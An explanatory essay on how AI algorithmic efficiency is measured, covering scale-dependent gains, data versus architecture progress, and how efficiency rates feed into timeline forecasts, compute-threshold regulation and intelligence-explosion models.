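A team that tested the new method at a loss of 5 would correctly report a gain of about 3, and a team that tested it at a loss of 2.5 would correctly report about 10. The new method is a scale-dependent innovation, so a single number can't describe its gain.

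The new method's gain over the old one also grows without any further invention as developers use more compute. When the new method uses compute C, the gain is C^0.2, so a developer who uses four times as much compute every year will see the gain grow by a factor of 4^0.2, or 32% a year.

### A ladder of model sizes

AI companies run such experiments to decide what goes into their next model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters. Before the full training run, the company trained a "ladder" of smaller models with about 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters. All had the same ratio of width to depth, and within each experiment they were trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter.

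Reflection first fits a curve to the losses of its current recipe,

L_base(C) = a·C^b + c,

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. It then trains models with a proposed change. If one of them reaches loss L with compute C, its compute efficiency is

CE = (1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b),

which is the compute-equivalent gain over the current recipe. Reflection treats differences of up to 5% as noise, because the random starting point of a run and the choice of test text can produce them. It accepts a change only if the gain is reliable across the ladder and the change doesn't make training less stable or lower the model's scores on other tests.

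The company tests new data mixtures and number formats in the same way. It sometimes combines many proposals in one run at the next size up, which shows early whether they interfere with each other. If the result matches the projection, that run becomes part of a new baseline.

Small-scale tests of training data must account for repetition. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, so some texts appeared several times. A small model trained on the same collection would hardly repeat anything, which would make a small but excellent dataset look better than it would in the full run. Reflection therefore shrinks the available text in proportion to the length of each smaller run.

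### Gains that do not multiply

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses ablation and scaling experiments to study the history of language models. Hans Gundlach led both this work and *The Price of Progress*. The paper's totals have changed since the first version in 2025, and the figures here come from the current version.

Gundlach's team ran the ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and used a threshold loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach.

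| Newer component | Older component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Applies the non-linear step inside a layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm after each layer | Keeps signals at a steady size | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm (both before each layer) | Keeps signals at a steady size | 1.09× |
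| Cosine schedule | Earlier schedules | Lowers the learning rate during training | under 1.05× |
| AdamW | SGD | Updates the parameters | 1.67× |

Estimates for the same component vary between studies. Gundlach's team found a 44% gain from rotary encoding and cites two other estimates, one of 10 to 30% and one of 70%. The 70% estimate comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, in which Sanderson and colleagues (2025) also measured the separate gains from recent components. Gundlach's team expects the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on the length of the training sequences.

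If each innovation's gain were independent of the others, the product of the gains would equal the total. The team tested this by reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as this "Retro" version. When the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is included, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9.

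*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares removing one innovation at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform far worse than it did in the Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Judging the progress in engines by that test would overestimate it, and the same would be true of every other part.

The two comparisons aren't independent evidence for this. In both, the product is about 2.7 times the measured gain, so the whole discrepancy comes from the four later changes. The size of the discrepancy also depends on how the gains are measured. The combined gain of 1.33 comes from fitted scaling curves, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. When the team also measured the combined gain from individual runs, it got 2.7, much closer to the product of 3.55. The changes probably overlap, but perhaps by much less than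 the headline figures suggest.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

In the scaling experiments, the team trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss. The exponents were −0.067 for the LSTM, −0.089 for the Retro Transformer and −0.093 for the modern Transformer.

The two Transformers' lines are nearly parallel, so the later components give about the same gain at every scale. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter, which explains the gains of 7.9 and 29 at two thresholds in the section on image classifiers. The fitted exponents imply that every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute raises its gain over an LSTM by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4.

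At the compute levels of 2017, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77-fold. Sanderson and colleagues had already suggested that the gain from this transition might depend on scale, and Gundlach's team quotes their estimate as 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. The fitted curves also show a dependence on scale, but they imply a gain of more than 100-fold at that compute level.

For 2023, the team uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model. Based on the curves, the Retro Transformer is about 1,300 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at that scale. The team divides this factor in two because early developers didn't use Transformers as well as they could have.

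In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model and only a little on more text. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach's team calculated the gain from this change without training any models. They assumed DeepMind's loss formula was correct, split each compute budget by the Kaplan rule (parameters proportional to C^0.73, tokens to C^0.27), and calculated how much compute that split wastes. The gain from the Chinchilla split is only about 1.1-fold at 10^18 FLOP and 1.2-fold at 10^20, where the two rules roughly agree, but it rises to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24.

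These factors hold only for developers who followed the Kaplan rule, and OpenAI departed from it. With GPT-3's training compute, the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion and 300 billion. By the same loss formula, the Chinchilla split would have reduced the compute needed to match the actual GPT-3 about 3-fold, compared with 11-fold for a version that followed the rule. The team acknowledges that it doesn't know which recipe many developers used. This uncertainty affects only how the factor of 1,300 is divided, since the Retro Transformers in the experiments already split compute well between parameters and data.

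| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with the Kaplan split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. By this measure, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. Most of the last factor comes from mixtures of experts. The team assumed a twofold gain for these, taken from other papers, because such models are hard to test at small sizes.

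A total gain of 3,360× over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 equals 2.1× a year. The earlier statistical study of published models gave 22,000×, or 2.8× a year, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. At a training budget of only 10^16 FLOP, the reconstructed total could be as low as 20×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that ten years of Moore's law would give more, 32×.

The first version of the paper came closer to the statistical estimate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes its total as 21,400-fold by 2025, or 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The 21,400 total is about six times the 3,360 total, partly because they refer to different years and compute budgets. Epoch AI describes the earlier extrapolation as reaching 10^23 FLOP, and on the current curves the extra compute would add about a factor of two. The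 remaining factor of about three comes from revised estimates.

### One series of models, two growth rates

When gains depend on scale, it is hard to give a single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate changes with the algorithm used as the reference. Suppose that every year a developer trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is about the historical trend for notable models. Gundlach's team calculates that the gain over an LSTM then grows by about 63% a year. The gain over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, stays at a factor of 2.

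Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is how fast the compute needed to match these models with an LSTM would grow. It is of little use to a developer who already uses Transformers and wants to know how much compute next year's methods will save. Continued growth in the advantage over the LSTM also does not guarantee any improvement on current methods.

The rate of zero depends on the assumption that a mixture of experts gives a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute. The two estimates differ widely, but if either is right, the series also shows progress against dense Transformers, and the share of the reconstructed gain that depends on scale is even higher than 88%.

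Newer experiments have found other changes of architecture that alter the slope. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested a model that becomes deeper during training. At 10^20 FLOP, a standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match it. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter version with eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the scaling curve. Its loss matched the curve's prediction, which corresponds to a 1.8-fold advantage, and they project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10^25 FLOP. The advantage grows by about 12% for every tenfold rise in compute, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than doubles. Changes of slope as large as the Transformer's may be very rare.

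### Small runs and long extrapolations

The largest models in the experiments by Gundlach's team used about 10^17 FLOP for training. Extending the Transformer's curve to 2023 means multiplying compute by about 100,000, which Epoch AI calls a heroic extrapolation. The LSTM's curve requires extrapolating even further. To match a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the fitted curves, over a hundred million times as much as any LSTM in the experiments.

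The curves fit very well within the measured range, with margins of error of at most 0.001 on the exponents, but small errors grow when the curves are extrapolated so far. The team varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, so these experiments can't rule out the statistical estimate of 22,000. The finding that two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain is more robust, because it held in every variation.

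Tuning could also change the slopes. Developers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has put that effort into LSTMs. For a small LSTM, the team first tried the published recommendation for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and got a loss of 6.5. Without dropout, the loss was 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about eight times as much compute. The team used the better setting, but if tuning another setting helped mainly at larger sizes, it would make the LSTM's line steeper and reduce the extrapolated gain.

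However, the short training sequences, each only 128 tokens long, may have reduced the Transformer's lead. Chen and colleagues note that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they exploit long contexts.

Another concern is that the models were small. Reflection found little signal in models below 0.5 billion active parameters, a threshold about 17 times the size of the team's largest Transformer. But Reflection was looking for improvements of a few per cent, and the gap between an LSTM and a Transformer is large enough to show up in tiny models. Small models are weaker evidence for the claim that later components help equally at every scale. The exponents of −0.089 and −0.093 are close, but if the difference is real, it would roughly double the gain from these components by 2023 compute levels. Some of these components also matter mainly because they keep large runs from failing, which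 an experiment with small models can't measure.

The experiments leave out training text and everything that happens after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. They say little about the recent gains in reasoning.

### Whether growing compute shaped the methods

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider why so much past progress favoured large training runs. Economists usually take capability to be proportional to effective compute, A·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative,

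capability = min(A, T) · T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows. They say Gundlach's team has shown "conclusively" that the simple product is wrong. The evidence points that way, but the result depends on too long an extrapolation to be conclusive.

They also suggest another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects a much larger budget next year has little reason to perfect small runs, and a laboratory without that budget couldn't confirm that a large-scale method works. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The slow progress measured at a fixed small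 scale would then be a poor guide to what is possible at that scale, which matters for forecasts of automated AI research.

The screening at Reflection shows one way this could happen. A change that helps only the small models on the ladder fails the test, even though it might be useful to someone who trains only small models. The test can also miss a change that hurts small models and would help only very large ones.

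The Transformer fits this explanation less well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that it already had a gain of about 77-fold at roughly the scale of its designers' smaller translation model, so it would have been worth adopting even if nobody had expected compute to grow. Cunningham and colleagues' argument seems more plausible for the refinements that followed, but no experiment has tested it.

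### Better training text

Changes in architecture alone don't seem to explain the fastest estimates of progress. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs aren't radically different. Better data is the obvious alternative explanation.

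Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) with the best argument for this view. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, adjust the mixture, and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also pay a great deal for data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. This spending shows that developers expect data to help, but not how much training compute it saves. Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds the argument partly persuasive, but notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

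Experiments can measure the effect of training data by training the same model on different datasets. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared web datasets, claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own best dataset. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach's team reports that most of the older datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The team considers a gain of up to threefold plausible for the period it studied, but too uncertain to include in its total.

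Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the training text and the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, using the same tokeniser and context length. Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so they used OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and better recipes over the same period gave a 3.7-fold gain.

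The separate gains, 12-fold from better text and 3.7-fold from a better recipe, multiply to about 44. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and text with the 2025 recipe and text, the gain was only about 15-fold, or 1.57× a year. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because a model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores. That analysis used a single run per combination at one compute budget, and the shortfall from 44 to 15 suggests that the gains overlap substantially. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, better text contributes more whichever change is made first. When the text is improved first, it gives 12-fold and the recipe then adds a factor of about 1.25. When the recipe is improved first, it gives 3.7-fold and the text then adds a factor of about 4.

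Starting in 2019 makes data improvements look relatively more important, because the switch to Transformers had already happened. The choice of benchmarks also matters. OLMES is mostly English multiple-choice questions, and UltraFineWeb contains text selected by a classifier trained to predict what would improve a model's performance. The Pile, which includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han expect tests of programming or problem-solving to give very different results. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, so the gains from newer recipes are less certain than the error bars suggest.

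They doubt that the balance would be the same in large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, less selective collection. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Much of the work on models also went into methods that keep large training runs from collapsing or running out of memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so the 3.7 figure doesn't reflect that work.

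Chen and colleagues provide a rough check at a larger scale. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the CORE benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. It is only 1.8 times as compute-efficient as a standard Transformer trained with their current methods and text. The remaining factor of about 11 must come from improvements that the standard Transformer shares. These include better text, which is probably one of the largest, a better split between parameters and tokens, and better tuning.

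## Putting an efficiency rate into a forecast

A forecaster usually wants to know when AI systems will do something that no system can do yet, whereas the studies described so far measure how cheaply newer methods reach a result that already exists. The standard way to connect the two is to calculate effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × compute-equivalent gain.

The gain is relative to the methods of some starting date, so effective compute is the amount those older methods would need to match the newer result. Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of 3 each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. The forecaster then estimates how much effective compute the future capability requires and looks for the year when the largest training runs reach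 it.

### How 300,000 times 25 became 7.5 million

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold gain in efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy to get their 7.5-million-fold figure. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in compute accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

They thought the product was defensible only for training runs close to the largest of 2018, to which the 300,000 applied by definition. They also explained that "effective" refers to a comparison with scaling up the models of 2012 until they match those of 2018, using more parameters, enough extra data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that".

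The remaining condition was that the 25-fold gain should be roughly right for these large runs, many of which trained systems to play games rather than label photographs. Hernandez and Brown argued that 25 was probably too low, partly because translation had improved 61-fold in three years. At that pace, the gain over six years would have been about 3,700-fold and the product about 1.1 billion, so the choice of task changes the answer about 150-fold. The calculation also applies a gain measured in runs the size of AlexNet's to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger, although some gains depend heavily on scale.

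### The rate inside timeline models

The best-known forecast built on such a product is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and asked when somebody could afford it. Her original median was around 2050, according to Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Ho cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in methods, and he places her most recent estimate in the 2030s. Her rate was low partly because she adjusted the measured rate downwards, since researchers may improve fastest on the benchmarks they measure. Tom Davidson used a similar argument in his model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI progress might accelerate sharply.

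The assumed efficiency rate can move a forecast date by about a decade. Suppose a target needs 10^10 times today's effective compute, and physical compute doubles every year. The target is about 24 years away if algorithmic efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, but about 13 years away if it improves 3-fold a year.

Epoch AI published a similar model in 2023 and explained each input. In its simplest form, transformative AI becomes possible in the first year in which

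A × I × F > T,

where A is the gain from better methods, I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys and T is the effective compute required. For A, Epoch AI started from Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for image classifiers, about 2.5× a year. It multiplied the logarithm of that rate by a "domain transfer" factor, because progress towards transformative models might be faster or slower than progress in vision. It also put a ceiling on the total gain.

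Both adjustments came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. In the published settings, the median transfer factor is about two-thirds, which lowers a rate of 2.5× a year to about 1.8×. The median ceiling is a total gain of roughly 160,000-fold, and growth slows as the gain approaches it. The 80% interval for the starting rate was originally 2.2× to 5.6× a year, also from a staff poll. It became 1.6× to 4.5× after the switch to the vision estimate, and Epoch AI raised it to 1.8× to 6.0× in October 2023. With these inputs, the model's median date was 2029, which Epoch AI described as the result of extending trends and not as its considered view.

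Davidson's takeoff model calculates progress from the resources that go into research instead of extending a fixed rate, so progress can speed up when AI systems begin to do some of the work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used an equation of the same family for its 2025 takeoff forecast. In these models, the historical efficiency rate helps determine how much progress a given increase in research effort produces, so an error in the rate can affect both the pace and the acceleration they predict.

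### Cheaper access and better performance

Pilz and colleagues distinguish between access and performance, and a forecaster can use the same rate to predict either when more people will be able to afford a present capability or how much more a fixed budget will achieve. The table shows both calculations for four of the published rates.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis of the rate | Time for a 100-fold fall | Yearly growth in effective compute if physical compute grows 4.5× |
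|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | Experiments with retrained language models | 6.2 years | 9.5× |
| 3× | Regression on published language models | 4.2 years | 13.5× |
| 10× | Ho's overall guess | 2.0 years | 45× |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average of lowest-compute records | 1.1 years | 270× |

The times are ln 100 / ln r, where r is the yearly factor. At 3× a year, for example, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 FLOP a little over four years from now.

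These times refer to operations. Dollar cost falls faster because chips improve as well. Suppose a large developer spends 100 times as much on training as a small one, both know the same methods, and neither changes its budget. If methods improve 3-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, the small developer can match the large one's present model in about 3.2 years. By then the large developer's budget also buys 100 times as much effective compute as it did, so it can still buy 100 times as much as the small developer.

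Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, even as older capabilities spread. In their basic model, budgets stay constant and everyone has the same methods. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. The lead narrows when performance reaches a level beyond which further gains have little use. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so cheaper training since then has helped others much more than the leaders. A developer can also release a model's parameters, which lets others use the capability without paying for the training.

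### What happens to a compute threshold

Some AI rules and proposals apply only to models trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. A regulator can measure training compute before anyone has tested the model, but the capability a given amount of compute produces changes as methods improve.

Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP because of a dangerous capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26. A tenfold fall in required compute brings that capability down to the limit. This takes about three years at 2.1× a year, two years at 3×, one year at 10× and seven months at 60×. To keep covering the capability, the regulator would have to lower the limit by the annual efficiency factor every year.

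*The Closing Window* considers a stricter arrangement, in which governments prohibit training above a threshold and gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. As methods improve, a small, unmonitored group of chips may eventually be enough to reach capabilities that now require training above the threshold. For example, 100 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. A capability that now requires 10^26 FLOP would come within their reach in about five years if efficiency improved 3× a year, or two and a half years at 10×. If new chips also became 1.4 times faster each year, the five years would shrink to four. A limit on the number of chips, unlike a limit in FLOP, therefore has to allow for better hardware.

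The author, Peter Barnett of MIRI, expects this kind of governance to become infeasible if efficiency keeps improving. In the extreme case, training would need only a single consumer chip. He therefore proposes restricting some research as well as training. He also stresses that preventing a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than controlling it afterwards. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model.

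A rule meant to cover only the most advanced developers would need the opposite change, with the regulator raising the threshold over time. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer whose runs are a tenth of the threshold today will cross it in about 18 months. A single FLOP threshold therefore cannot track both a fixed level of danger and the frontier for long.

### Errors in the conversion

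The efficiency rate must exclude gains that the forecast already counts in another factor. Epoch AI's model has a separate factor, F, for the number of operations a dollar buys. A forecaster who took the efficiency factor, A, from a price series would count better chips twice, in both F and A. At Gundlach and colleagues' hardware factor of 1.43 a year, that would overstate effective compute about sixfold after five years, on top of any error from changing profit margins.

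The last row of the table above shows why it is risky to apply a catch-up rate to the frontier. Growth of 270-fold a year would multiply effective compute by about 73,000 in two years. But Scher's 60× includes distilled models, and Epoch AI's newsletter points out that effective compute only partly applies to them. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, distillation produces an access effect with little or no performance effect.

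Applying a rate measured on one task to another requires a guess about how the two rates differ, and informed people have disagreed about whether the new rate should be higher or lower. Hernandez and Brown expected the vision rate to understate progress on the capabilities they cared about, while a poll of Epoch AI's staff gave a lower rate for transformative models. The rate researchers measured for language models in 2024 was close to the one for vision. This gives some support for applying the vision rate to text prediction, but not to tasks such as long research projects, for which nobody has a comparable series of measurements. Applying a rate at a different scale is just as risky, because part of the measured gain may come from the growth of training runs, which the forecaster would then count twice.

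### When compute stops growing so fast

Most extrapolations keep the efficiency rate constant whatever happens to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that efficiency would grow more slowly if compute did, because researchers need compute for the experiments that test their ideas.

Their equation for the quality of methods, A, is

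dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the growth rate of efficiency eventually halves too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at current growth rates, most of this adjustment would take only months.

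Suppose growth in training compute slows from 4.5× a year to about 2.1×, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency keeps improving at their estimate of about 3.5× a year, effective compute would grow 22,600-fold over the next five years. If efficiency growth also halves on that scale, to about 1.9× a year, effective compute would grow only about 980-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the idea to METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same milestone is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer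 because more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slower compute growth. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delays also lengthen, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

The evidence for their model is limited. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with similar slopes. This shows what a developer gains from a larger run with fixed methods, but it doesn't test the assumption that compute for experiments, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits how much methods improve. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation and find that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, not 50%. But that result relies on another uncertain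 estimate, of how much researchers and compute each contribute.

More recent data fit the argument less well. On METR's updated tasks, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. If growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, compute for research and training should also have started growing about 50% faster. Ho also observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, though developers may have spent more on experiments instead. The proportional rule is still a useful alternative to a constant rate, because researchers have not been able to observe what happens to efficiency when compute growth slows sharply.

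### Efficiency and self-sustaining acceleration

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their equation that only compute for experiments limits progress. Under this assumption, AI systems that do research can't accelerate progress without more chips. Other researchers ask whether such systems could set off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with a fixed number of chips.

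Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides this question into two conditions. AI systems must take over the remaining research tasks fast enough, since the tasks that only people can do would otherwise slow all the research. The systems must also become efficient enough at the tasks they have taken over. If they don't, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks.

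The second condition concerns inference efficiency. A laboratory's automated researchers are copies of a trained model, so their output depends on how much each operation accomplishes when the model runs. If inference becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Halving the compute needed to train a model doesn't by itself add researchers. In his model, Tadepalli also counts doing a task better as an efficiency gain, equivalent to doing it with less compute.

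Most efficiency estimates concern training, and the inference estimates are based on few models and short periods. Tadepalli therefore pooled four rates, using the natural logarithms of the yearly factors, so 0.92 in the table corresponds to 2.5× a year.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Logarithm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of inference on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1.17 | 1/2 |
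| Training compute for language models, from a regression | 2.7× | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers, from a regression | 2.5× | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Gains in retrained language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Pooled rate | 2.5× | 0.92 | |

He then divided the pooled rate by the growth in research effort. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a logarithmic rate of 0.86, so the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling that the next round of progress requires. The 95% interval for the return is 0.45 to 2.52, which includes values below 1, and the process fades out if the return stays below 1.

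The corresponding return for the takeover of tasks is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect the spread of weak published evidence. The efficiency rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, the other five inputs add up to 24%, and the rest comes from combinations of inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

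Even this probably understates how much the result depends on the efficiency rate. Tadepalli set the width of his pooled distribution by averaging the uncertainty within each study, which ignores the disagreement between studies. The resulting range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the lowest of his four estimates, 0.09. Divided by the same 0.86, the inference rate alone gives a return of 1.36, while the scale-independent rate alone gives 0.10. The inference rate also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, their hardware-adjusted figure for competition mathematics was 1.9× a year, which gives a return of 0.75.

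The denominator, growth in research effort, is uncertain too. Tadepalli divides efficiency gains measured partly over a decade by staff growth measured mostly since 2022. If research effort includes the compute used for experiments, its growth rises from 0.86 to about 1.15 and the return drops to 0.80. He acknowledges that his model leaves out experimental compute, but in Whitfill and colleagues' main equation it is the only input to better methods. The two papers therefore make opposite assumptions about what limits research, and a more precise efficiency rate would not show which is right.

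The most prominent recent argument for taking an explosion seriously relies on a higher return. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if AI systems did all the research, the return stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared. They also expect that, after full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". An expansion that large in under a year would require a rate above 100× a year. Of the estimates described earlier, only some price series and a few lowest-compute records over short periods are that fast. At the 2.5× a year in Tadepalli's pool, the same expansion would take five years.

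Ho thinks that earlier calculations of the return used too low a rate, 3× a year, and that his own figure of 10× would raise the return several-fold. The return is proportional to the logarithm of the rate, so raising the rate from 3× to 10× roughly doubles it if research effort stays the same. He also thinks the estimated return may be much too high, because some measured progress came from larger training runs and not from research. That source of progress would run out if the stock of chips were fixed. On balance, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he reviewed the evidence, but still possible.

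### Choosing between 2× and 10× a year

Ho's February 2026 estimate is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It covers all training compute, including post-training, and counts better data as well as better algorithms. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and wrote that his answer might change from one day to the next.

Much of the gap between Ho's figure and lower rates comes from his broader definition. The 2.1× from retrained language models leaves out better text and post-training, and the 3× from the 2024 regression leaves out most of what post-training adds. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training alone adds another 3× a year. Multiplying the two 3× rates gives 9×, close to Ho's figure, but he doesn't derive it this way and gives Anthropic's estimate little weight because the company offered no reasoning for it.

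Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5× is harder to reconcile with 10×, because the time horizon does reflect post-training. They estimated how much growth in effective compute the rise in the time horizon seemed to require, then subtracted the growth in training compute. But their conversion from time horizon to compute relied on only two model families, and the 95% interval of about 2× to 37× includes Ho's guess. Tadepalli's 2.5× is lower mainly because he gave weight to the scale-independent rate. That rate is better suited to measuring progress with fixed compute than to a forecast in which training runs keep growing.

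For a forecast of how soon smaller developers will match a present model, 10× a year is a reasonable central value, since they benefit from better data, published methods and distillation. For a forecast of the frontier, about 3× a year seems safer, because some of those advantages don't help the leading developer and the forecast already includes physical compute as a separate factor. In either case, the uncertainty grows quickly with the length of the forecast. Over three years, the low end of Ho's interval reduces the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of 8, and the high end reduces it by a factor of 125,000.
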